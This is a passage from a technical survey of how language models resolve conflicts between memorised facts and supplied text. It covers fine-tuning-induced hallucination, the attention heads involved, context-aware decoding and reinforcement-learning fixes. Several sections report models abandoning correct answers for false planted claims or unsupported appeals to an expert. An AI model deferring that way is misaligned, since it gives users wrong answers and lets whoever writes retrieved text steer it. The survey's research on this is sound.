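where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The equation explains 86% of the variance. Learning an unknown fact therefore cost slightly more accuracy than learning a known example gained. On kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning, both effects were less than half as large.

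The next table shows accuracy in percentages. "Firmly known" facts are those for which the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts.

| Fine-tuned on | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Firmly known facts, at the peak | Firmly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly known facts only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| A natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
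| Unknown facts only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Unknown facts make up 36% of the source dataset, but training on this natural mixture did little damage. The large losses came from training only on unknown facts, for far longer than was useful. Hallucination here means a wrong answer to a question asked without a document, which is a failure of factuality. The experiment didn't test whether the model would contradict a supplied document.

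*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern. The model's accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers removed the unknown facts from the training data, so those facts, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the loss.

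One possible reason is that the model applies new answers too widely. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County might be more likely to answer "Hubbard County" when asked about another place.

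*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) measured smaller changes, which may not show up as wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on new events and checked 151 historical facts that it had known well. The correct answer became less probable for 94.7% of them. The average change corresponds to multiplying each token's probability by about 0.44. Because the researchers chose facts to which the model had given high probabilities, almost any disturbance would tend to lower those probabilities. Their own training method, which mixed in general-purpose data, reduced the share of facts that became less probable to 68.9%.

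### Teaching a model to contradict itself

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on new facts with training it on statements that contradict what it has already learned. The researchers taught GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, 2,000 facts, such as a person's mother tongue, and then 1,000 more. After the second batch, the model still recalled about 93% of the first. They then trained it on statements that contradicted facts from the second batch. The model forgot most of the first 2,000 facts, even though none of these statements concerned them.

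| Contradicting facts taught | Unrelated facts recalled | Unrelated facts recalled when only 8,000 selected neurons could change | Contradicting facts recalled when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 59.6% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 54.2% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 44.2% |

(The last column refers to training without the limit on neurons, which are the network's individual computing units.)

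The model learned at least 99% of the contradicting facts in their original wording. Training only the neurons most relevant to those facts protected some unrelated facts when there were 10 or 100 contradictions, but hardly any when there were 1,000. GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J also lost much more unrelated knowledge when trained on contradictions than when trained on new facts.

The result for ten facts is the most dramatic but also the least convincing. Clemente and colleagues write that fewer contradictions did less damage, but under ordinary fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more damage than a thousand. Repeating ten sentences until a small model has learned them might ruin its recall whether or not they contradict anything. The researchers used batches this small only for contradictions, so they can't rule this out.

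The comparison with 1,000 facts is better matched, but the model needed twice as many passes to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, and the extra training could have caused some of the damage. An experiment with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, partly addressed this by using the same training settings for both kinds of fact. Contradictions still did far more damage, even though the models learned fewer of them, which is the study's best evidence that contradiction itself contributes to the damage.

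The forgotten facts were also ones the researchers had only just taught. Facts from a model's original training, which usually appeared in many wordings, may be harder to forget. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one repeated sentence let a model recall a fact and recognise paraphrases of it. But the model was worse at applying the fact, or combining it with others, than one trained on varied examples. Repeating the sentence more often did not consistently help.

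Clemente and colleagues suggest that models should add a new fact alongside the old one instead of overwriting it, much as people remember that Pluto used to count as a planet but no longer does. To do this, the training software would first have to detect the contradiction. In their tests, a simple classifier used GPT-2's internal activity to distinguish familiar, new and contradicting facts with 94.7% accuracy. But many of the new facts were about invented people, which probably made them easier to recognise.

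### Why a fact can be both stubborn and fragile

A model may keep stating a memorised fact when a prompt contradicts it, yet lose the same fact during training on something else. This can happen because training changes the model's weights, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged and affects answers only while it is present. The model computes its answer from the prompt and its memory together, and a strong memory can outweigh the prompt.

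Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives the answers in the training data, and ordinary training has no step at which the model can reject an answer. Resistance appears only as slower learning. GPT-2, for example, needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictions. Because many facts share the same weights, each adjustment can also disturb unrelated facts.

Firm knowledge of a fact protects it much better from a false prompt than it seems to from further training. When Jeripity Venkata told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use its own knowledge, the model repeated a false document's answer for 11.8% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and for none about the most-viewed. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model trained only on unknown facts lost 42% of its peak accuracy on firmly known facts and 31% on facts it had known less reliably. *Popular Knowledge Propagates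 More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that research on forgetting usually measures losses over whole sets of facts, which doesn't show which facts are most vulnerable.

Smith and colleagues' account, in which two facts typically overlap by 1/√N in a space of N dimensions, allows a rough estimate of how the damage builds up. If changing one fact disturbs every other fact by that proportion, each change causes a 1% disturbance in a space of 10,000 dimensions. If 1,000 changes disturb a fact in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and the total disturbance is √1,000 × 1%, or about 32%. If they all push the same way, the total is 1,000%, or ten times the strength of the fact's own signal.

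*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found evidence of such a shared push. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of 422 old facts. Recall rose to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps of training on new facts and later collapsed. When the researchers removed a single dominant direction from the model, recall stayed close to its original level throughout the steps where it had otherwise collapsed. Removing a random direction made no difference. Much of the old knowledge must still have been in the weights, even though the model could no longer produce it. Removing the dominant direction also made the model worse at the new facts, so the change that blocked the old facts had also helped it learn the new ones.

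## What happens inside the model during a conflict

A false sentence in the prompt changes a model's answer by altering the calculations that the weights perform. With an open model, researchers can record those calculations, switch off individual parts of the model and see whether the answer changes. They have found that some parts push towards the memorised answer and others towards the answer in the prompt, but some can do either, depending on the prompt.

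### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and the running state

The models in these experiments are transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, its state, and passes the states through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the state:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output.

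The attention output comes from several parallel attention heads. Each head gives every token in the text so far a weight, then adds a transformed mixture of their states to the current token's state. This moves information from one place in the text to another. A feed-forward layer works on one token's state at a time, and earlier research found that these layers store many of the model's facts. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers and 1,200 heads.

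To choose the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the final state of the last token. If one answer's score is higher than another's by d, the first answer is e^d times as probable as the second. The final state is a sum that includes each attention head's output, so researchers can estimate how much each head contributed to the difference in scores. A head that raises Warsaw's score by 2 relative to London's multiplies the odds of Warsaw over London by about 7.

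### From a country's name to two competing answers

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, followed this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital of France. They kept only countries whose capitals the model had given correctly without the false statement. They switched off parts of a few neighbouring layers at a time, or stopped the last token from attending to particular words, and measured the change in the answer's probability. Their results suggest this sequence:

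1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers enrich the states of the names in the prompt, so that the state of "France" carries more information about the country.
2. Attention heads bring the question to the last token, first the relation (capital of) and then the country.
3. In the later layers, some heads extract "Paris" from the state of "France", while others copy "Rome" from the false statement.
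4. Both contributions enter the last token's state, and the answer with the higher total score wins.

Different words in the false statement favour different answers. When the model answered "Paris", blocking its access to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, but blocking its access to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less probable.

Attention heads can also store facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that carry a country's name to the last token. One of them produces some capital cities even from the country's representation before any layer has added information to it.

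In another test, the prompt gave both the right capital and a wrong one. GPT-2 XL chose the right one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of extracting it from its internal representation of the country. An answer that matches the model's memory therefore doesn't always come directly from memory. Jin and colleagues infer that the attention heads can select the statement that agrees with memory, but they don't explain how.

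### Scaling and removing heads

Yu and colleagues had earlier found that they could control most answers about capitals through a single head. They estimated each head's contribution to the two answers on 200 prompts and looked for a memory head, which favours the memorised answer, and a context head, which favours the context answer. They then multiplied the chosen head's output by a constant, where 0 removes the head's contribution and a negative value reverses it.

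In Pythia-1.4B, multiplying the output of a single memory head, one of the model's 384 heads, by −0.7 reduced memorised answers from 43% to 4% and raised context answers from 26% to 86% over the full set of capital-city prompts. The effect of a country's frequency also disappeared. But the negative multiplier both removes the head's normal contribution and adds a push against the memorised answer that the unmodified model doesn't produce.

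Making the model rely on memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because feed-forward layers also store facts.

The head is specific to geography, not a general switch between memory and context. Its weights mainly promote geographical words, and the same intervention failed on a broader set of facts, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip. On those facts, it reduced both memorised and context answers and produced more invalid ones.

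Jin and colleagues removed several heads at once. To rank them, they first ran the model on a prompt with the false capital blanked out and recorded each head's output. They then ran the original prompt again, substituting one recorded output at a time, to see how much each head affected the balance between the two answers. Finally, they set the output of the most obstructive heads to zero. These are the results for capital cities, as percentages of all answers:

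| Model | Heads removed | Memorised answer | Context answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 59.2 | 40.8 |
| | Context heads | 97.9 | 0.6 |
| | Memory heads | 27.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| | Context heads | 93.3 | 1.6 |
| | Memory heads | 0.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2-7B | None | 46.3 | 53.7 |
| | Context heads | 98.1 | 1.2 |
| | Memory heads | 1.6 | 97.4 |

Removing the heads chosen using questions about capitals also increased memorised answers to other geographical questions, though the effect was smaller. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42% to 74% for official languages and from 42% to 53% for continents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions, and they didn't measure how removing them affected the models' general abilities.

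### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether each head has a fixed job, as the labels "memory head" and "context head" suggest. They put the same false claim in the prompt as either one sentence or a coherent paragraph. Using the one-sentence prompt, they identified the four heads in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer. They then removed the same heads with the paragraph prompt. The table shows the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points.

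| Head removed | One sentence: context answer | One sentence: memorised answer | Paragraph: context answer | Paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

All four act as memory heads when the prompt has one false sentence. With a paragraph, the last two act as context heads, since removing them makes the context answer less probable. (A preprint calls all four context heads, but Li, Chen and Tong corrected this in the conference version.)

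An attention head's output depends on the states it receives from earlier layers, so a head can switch, and interventions that work separately can interfere with each other. With a false paragraph, the model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

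Li, Chen and Tong show how this can happen with a theoretical model that has two layers and one head in each. The first head lets each token's state carry information about the token before it. The second head uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word and copy whatever followed it. The second head also stores facts, so it can produce either answer. It gives the memorised answer when

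exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄.

Here C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the copied word and to the subject of the fact, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. If the copied word dominates, both heads look like context heads. But once a researcher removes the first head, the second can no longer locate the word to copy and recalls the fact instead. If the researcher also removes the second head, the model loses the memorised answer the researcher wanted.

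Their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), avoids this problem by running the model twice. They first use only four examples to select a few heads that have the desired effect whether the prompt contains no false text, a false sentence or a false paragraph. In the first run, they leave the model unchanged and save those heads' outputs. In the second, they add scaled copies of the saved outputs, some with negative scaling, to the same heads' outputs. The adjustments are therefore based on outputs that other interventions had not altered.

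The table shows how often Gemma-2B gave the correct memorised answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Method | No false text | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Removing heads with Jin and colleagues' method | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE without the second run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

After a false paragraph, the unmodified model almost never gave the memorised answer. With JuICE, it gave nearly as many correct answers as it did without any false text, so the facts were still accessible. In Llama 2-7B, JuICE was hardly better than the older method when the false text was a single sentence (82.5% against 82.0%) but much better when it was a paragraph (83.0% against 54.5%).

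JuICE can also steer a model towards the context. On five tests of context use, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%. But a person must choose in advance whether to steer towards the context or the model's memory, so the method doesn't help determine whether a document contains a true update or a false claim.

### Wrong answers from correct documents

Most of these experiments used false statements and one-word answers. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined longer responses by Llama 2-7B to questions and other requests that came with accurate documents. Human annotators had marked which responses contained claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support.

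The researchers calculated two scores for each response. The context score measures how similar the state of the token the model is writing is to the final states of the document tokens that an attention head attends to most. The memory score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the predicted probabilities of the next token. Hallucinated responses had lower average context scores in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads and higher memory scores in the later feed-forward layers.

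In 77.5% of hallucinated cases, GPT-4o judged that the passage the attention heads attended to most contained the information that exposed the error. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly loses this information after the heads have found it, while the later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge.

To test for causal effects, researchers disrupted 32 attention heads that tend to copy text and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change reduced the probability of correct responses much more than the same change to neighbouring parts did. This shows that correct responses depend on those heads and layers, but a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation. A gentler intervention strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers whenever the scores suggested a hallucination. It made responses somewhat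 more truthful, according to GPT-4o.

The evidence for the role of stored knowledge is weaker. The memory score counts any change a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, whether or not it comes from a memorised fact. When the model could answer correctly without the document, its memory scores were lower than in hallucinated responses. A high score may therefore often mean that the model lacks the fact and is guessing, rather than that a firm memory is overriding the document.

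Jin and colleagues also found that switching off the late feed-forward layers had little or no effect on answers about capitals. The tasks may explain the difference, since a long response requires much more than recalling one name. The combined score detected hallucinations only slightly better than existing methods on the main dataset, ranking a random hallucinated response above a random correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

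### How late the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for where in the network one answer becomes clearly more probable than the other. They used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into word probabilities as if it were the final state. For each of their 31 models, they averaged the difference between the log-probabilities of the false and true capitals over 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 XL extracts the answer mainly in its later layers.

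The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but an earlier state could already determine that answer in a form the lens can't read. An average close to zero could also come from prompts that lean strongly in opposite directions.

*Where Knowledge Collides* reports a similarly late conflict when both answers are in the weights. The researchers further trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as their university. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of each model without the contradictory versions. In GPT-2 XL, both copies' predictions grew steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, the predictions became less certain in the copy trained on contradictions, while they kept getting more certain in the other. The other three models behaved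 similarly. This study also used the logit lens, so it has some of that method's weaknesses.

The researchers then used JuICE to switch the model from one stored answer to the other. This worked in 84–99% of cases for invented people but only 48–78% for real subjects. For real subjects, they also found fewer attention heads that supported just one of the two answers, perhaps because the original training data had already mentioned the competing answers in many other contexts.

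They also looked for a general mechanism for resolving conflicts by selecting heads that were important in at least half of the cases. Intervening on those heads changed at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% about real subjects. The researchers suggest that separate sets of heads and other parts retrieve each fact, and that the strongest signal determines the answer. Their search was coarse and left out feed-forward layers, so it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

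### When true and false change places

If a model's internal state showed which statements it treated as true, researchers could use it to tell a suppressed fact from a forgotten one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such signals can reverse. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they recorded the model's state as it processed a "yes" or "no" answer to a factual question. They then used a simple classifier to find a direction in that state that separated true answers from false ones.

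Their first direction reversed when the user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few deliberately wrong answers. They suspected that the direction tracked the expected answer instead of the true one, so they retrained the classifier on both normal and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that stayed the same in both.

Even the new direction reversed during longer conversations. In one script, the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers about these subjects lay on the "true" side of the direction, while answers to basic science questions mostly stayed where they were. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, compared with a drop from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

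The model hadn't written this conversation, so reading a script was enough to produce the reversal. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as the model taking on a role, rather than a fundamental change in its knowledge. This fits the earlier experiment in which Llama 3.2-3B recovered most of its correct answers once the persuasive conversation was removed from the prompt.

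The signal was measured after the answer had appeared in the text, so the measurement can't show that the signal caused the model's choice. In separate tests, pushing the model's internal state in one direction before it answered sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A developer therefore can't assume that a signal identified in short prompts will mean the same thing in a long chat.

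### From interventions to ordinary use

If removing a head changes the answer, the head matters for that prompt, but it may have a different role in other prompts, as the experiments with false paragraphs show. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the model normally resolves conflicts in the same way. Adding a strong enough signal for "Paris" would produce "Paris" regardless of how the unmodified model arrived at "Rome".

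The experiments that changed individual heads used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently. For example, the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found were strong in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

The short prompts in the capital-city tests also leave out much of what happens in ordinary use, because the two answers compete only once, at the last token. In a long reply, the model predicts every token in turn and can attend to everything it has already written. If a reasoning model recalls "Paris" early in its reasoning, later heads can copy it from there, just as GPT-2 XL copied the right capital when the prompt supplied it. Removing a memory head at that point might make little difference, because the memorised answer would already be in the context.

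## Attempts to make models follow the context, and their costs

Adjusting the right attention heads can make a model rely more on a document, but researchers first have to find those heads. Other methods adjust the model's output probabilities or train it further, and each also tests an explanation of why models keep memorised answers. If magnifying the document's influence corrects an answer, the document must already have had some influence, but too little. If a little training corrects it, the model could already use documents but had not learned to do so consistently.

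### Amplifying the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. For every token, the software runs the model with the document in the prompt and again without it. It then scores each candidate token as

(1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it.

With α at 0, this is ordinary decoding. As α grows, the formula increasingly favours tokens that the document made more likely.

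In the earlier Amazon Web Services example, the document correctly names Matt Garman as chief executive, but the model has memorised Andy Jassy. If each name is treated as one token, Jassy might score 7 and Garman 2 without the document, and 6 and 4 with it. The document raises Garman's score and lowers Jassy's, but Jassy's is still higher.

| α | Jassy | Garman | Probability of Garman, if only these two are possible |
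|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 38% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 98% |

The top-ranked answer changes when α exceeds two-thirds. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for conflicts. Their method raised the share of answers that matched the context from 9.6% to 37.7% in LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, on the swapped-name passages of Longpre and colleagues. Neither the weights nor the passages had changed, so in many of these cases the passage must already have been raising the probability of its answer, but not by enough to make it the top-ranked one.

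Memory wasn't the only obstacle, because the same model's accuracy also rose on the unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. Those passages contain the true answer, so the model's memory should seldom have contradicted them. Some of the gain may have come from copying the passage's wording more closely, since the test required an exact match.

### Damage to answers that were already right

If a model already knows an answer, a document that confirms it changes the answer's score very little. Amplifying such changes can then favour a worse answer whose score rose more. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, asked Llama-3.1-8B who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man* and gave it a passage containing the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model correctly answered Rashida Jones, but with context-aware decoding it answered Zooey Rice. Suppose Jones scores 8 with the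 passage and 7 without it, while Rice scores 6 and 1. At α = 1, Jones then gets 9 and Rice gets 11.

Across six open models, context-aware decoding raised scores on counterfactual passages by 7.8 points on average and lowered them on ordinary passages by 2.1. Doubling its strength increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points. At normal strength, it turned 7.1% of the models' correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones.

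Lee, Park and Lim attribute part of the problem to the usual method of comparing prompts with and without the document. The prompt without the document also lacks the instruction to use it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the document with that of the instruction. Their method compares the full prompt with two others, one that reverses the instruction and one that substitutes an unrelated passage, and amplifies each difference by its own amount. This raised scores by 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong and took about three times as long to generate text.

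Their measurements help explain why instructions alone often fail, since an instruction to use the passage affected the models' output only weakly. Substituting the passage changed the log-probability of the output a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. The instruction's effect was more than twice as large when the passage conflicted with what the model had memorised as it was with the original passages. A stricter instruction raised the score on swapped-name passages by 3.4 points, and the new decoding method added another 6.5.

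Amplification does more harm when a passage is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) describes a model that correctly dated the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to 1 January 1979, but answered 1978 after reading a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with such passages under two scoring methods.

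| | Exact match | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 60.4% | 40.8% |
| Passage, ordinary decoding | 36.2% | 51.3% |
| Passage, context-aware decoding | 11.4% | 32.5% |

Adding the passages lowered performance under one scoring method but not the other. Under both methods, context-aware decoding did much worse than ordinary decoding with the same passages.

Tao and Agrawal's method chooses a source for each token. It uses the model's memory if the model is confident without the passage and the passage barely changes the prediction. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, and it amplifies the passage's influence only when that prediction is uncertain, which happened for 1–2% of tokens. In a small test, a version that never amplified did about as well, so most of the benefit comes from choosing between the sources. Because the method returns to memory only when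 the passage has little influence, it protects against irrelevant text but not against persuasive falsehoods.

### Training a model to use its sources

To reduce the resistance they had measured in T5, Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to its training data, about a quarter as many as the original examples, and made the swapped name the correct answer. On new questions with familiar answers, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a separate set of questions about news. But it fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on questions from the training set, where memory had been most useful.

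T5 could evidently use passages, but its earlier training had often let it succeed without them. This agrees with the later finding by Goyal and colleagues that redundant passages teach a model to rely on memory. But the passage's answer counted as correct in every altered example, so the training did not teach the model to tell true passages from false ones. Longpre and colleagues had noted that the model's original tendency to keep memorised answers gave some accidental protection against planted misinformation. On familiar questions, for instance, it usually kept the correct number when a passage gave a name instead. The near-zero ratios after training suggest that it would lose much of this protection.

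Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The definition of success determines what the model learns. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier methods. Trustworthy-Alignment rewards answers based on counterfactual passages, whereas Knowledgeable-R1 encourages a model to rely on memory when the passage is misleading. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes how Knowledgeable-R1 samples some answers with a prompt for memorised knowledge and others with a prompt for the supplied text, so training can reinforce either.

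ReCon trains one model on both context–memory conflicts and conflicts between passages (inter-context conflicts). The standard training procedure has the model attempt each question several times, then scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in five succeeds, it scores +2 and each failure scores −0.5. If all five fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model often fails every attempt at questions with one kind of conflict, that kind has little influence on training. When ReCon detects this imbalance, it returns to failed questions of that kind and restarts an attempt from a point where the model's uncertainty jumped.

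The table shows the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Context–memory conflicts | Inter-context conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning on both | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.2 | 74.8 |
| Context–memory first, then inter-context | 69.2 | 79.7 |
| Inter-context first, then context–memory | 77.3 | 70.8 |
| ReCon | 83.0 | 82.0 |

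Training the model on the two kinds in turn left it better at whichever came last, so skill at one did not carry over fully to the other. ReCon also scored 58.0 against standard training's 49.2 on context–memory conflicts in a test it hadn't trained on. These scores measure how often a model reached the designated answer, but they don't separate how often it accepted a correction from how often it rejected a falsehood.

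### Detecting the conflict first

Another approach gives the model information about the conflict without changing its weights. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector called TCR that scores how well the text matches the question's topic, whether the two are factually consistent, and how likely the model is to answer correctly without the text.

To separate topic from truth, they trained two encoders, which turn sentences into lists of numbers. The topic encoder gives similar numbers to a statement, its paraphrase and its contradiction, while the factual encoder gives similar numbers only to the statement and its paraphrase. A small network then converts the three scores into extra inputs placed before the prompt. Together, these components add only 0.3% to the number of parameters.

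TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for simply prompting the model and 79.1 for the best competing method. When Llama-3-8B answered Natural Questions using one page from Google, it was right 54.8% of the time with TCR and 51.2% with the best alternative. The model switched from its memorised answer to the text's about 42% of the time when the third score was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7.

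In the paper's equations, the factual score compares the text with the question, which contains no answer, so it isn't clear how this score could detect a contradiction with the model's memory. Ye and colleagues claim that TCR makes models resist misleading text, but the table for that claim labels lower scores as better while ranking the highest scores as best.

*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) similarly predicts whether there is a conflict, then decodes conflicting and non-conflicting cases differently. No approach has proved best overall. Augenstein reports a comparison of techniques, ranging from prompts to changes inside the model, in which the best technique varied from model to model. If one defect caused most failures to use the context, one remedy would probably have done best more often.

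### When the supplied claim is false

In the tests of decoding methods, a higher score on counterfactual passages means that the model accepted more false statements. Lee, Park and Lim gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage stating that Paige O'Hara played Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*. Without either decoding method, the model correctly answered Gwendoline Christie, which was scored as an error, and both methods changed its answer to Paige O'Hara, which was scored as correct. Lee, Park and Lim acknowledge the danger and recommend that systems check any text retrieved from sources they don't control before using it.

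Models often give up correct answers even without such methods. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, September 2026) reports a test of four models on 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in English and four Indian languages. Each model answered every question once alone and once with each of ten added sentences, giving 220,000 responses in total. Most of the sentences attributed a wrong option to some source, such as "A subject expert chose option X." The wrong option stayed the same for each question, so only the sentence around it changed.

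The table shows how often a model switched to the named wrong option, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the added sentence.

| Model | A subject expert chose it | Most people chose it | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
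| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |

Across all four models, the rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. The sentence contained no argument or evidence, and anyone could have written it.

Gemma switched most often in the first column, but it also made the most use of the stated reliability, deferring often to a source described as right 90% of the time and almost never to one described as right 20% of the time. Qwen deferred about equally to both, which is harder to justify. GPT-5.4 switched least, but the stated reliability also had little effect on its answers.

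Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The models answered only 49% of the questions correctly on their own, so some of the answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. When the expert's choice was correct, accuracy rose to 84.9%, and when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 30.0%. With an irrelevant sentence of similar length, it was 49.9%. If the expert is right with probability r, the expected accuracy is

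84.9r + 30.0(1 − r),

which is above 49.9 whenever r is more than about 36%. On questions this hard, the models would gain by deferring to any expert who was right even half the time. Real experts' mistakes may be more tempting than randomly chosen wrong options, which would raise the threshold.

The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't give a better response than keeping their answer or switching. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. Ravikiran and Vohra recommend that future tests let a model express uncertainty or ask for evidence. They also didn't measure how often the irrelevant sentence led to the same wrong option, so the smallest rates in the table may reflect only ordinary instability.

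### Whether to follow the text or weigh it

The case for following the text is strongest when somebody has chosen that text for the task. A contract, a patient's file or this week's price list may contain information that the model could not have memorised. Errors are also easier to trace than in a memorised answer, because a reader can find the line the answer came from and correct it. Shi and colleagues assume that the text was chosen this way when they write of overriding memory with "reliable and trusted information".

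Often nobody has checked the pages that a search returns, so a model that follows every page it retrieves lets whoever wrote those pages decide its answers. The model's memory of a famous fact may draw on thousands of documents, and one conflicting page is a weak reason to override it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should check the text. Lee, Park and Lim want the surrounding system to check it before it reaches the model. This works if the system can use only trusted publishers. But to reject a page that names the wrong capital, a filter needs the correct one to compare against, so the same choice between text and memory arises in the filter.

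A model must first identify its task. If someone asks about a document's contents, as in a request for a summary, the answer should come from the document. If someone asks what is true, the answer should depend on how reliable the source is, whether the fact could have changed, and how confident the model is in its own answer.

The earlier formula for weighing an update assumed that the model was sure what was true at its cutoff. To drop that assumption, let m be the probability that the memorised answer is right today. This is roughly the probability that it was right at the cutoff multiplied by the probability that the fact hasn't changed since. If such texts are right with probability r, the odds in favour of the text's answer are

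(1 − m)/m × r/(1 − r).

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Fact | Memory right at the cutoff | Changed since | Text from a source that is right 95% of the time | Text from a source that is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive | 99% | 20% | 5 to 1 for the text | 4 to 1 for memory |
| The author of a famous novel | 99% | 0% | 5 to 1 for memory | 99 to 1 for memory |
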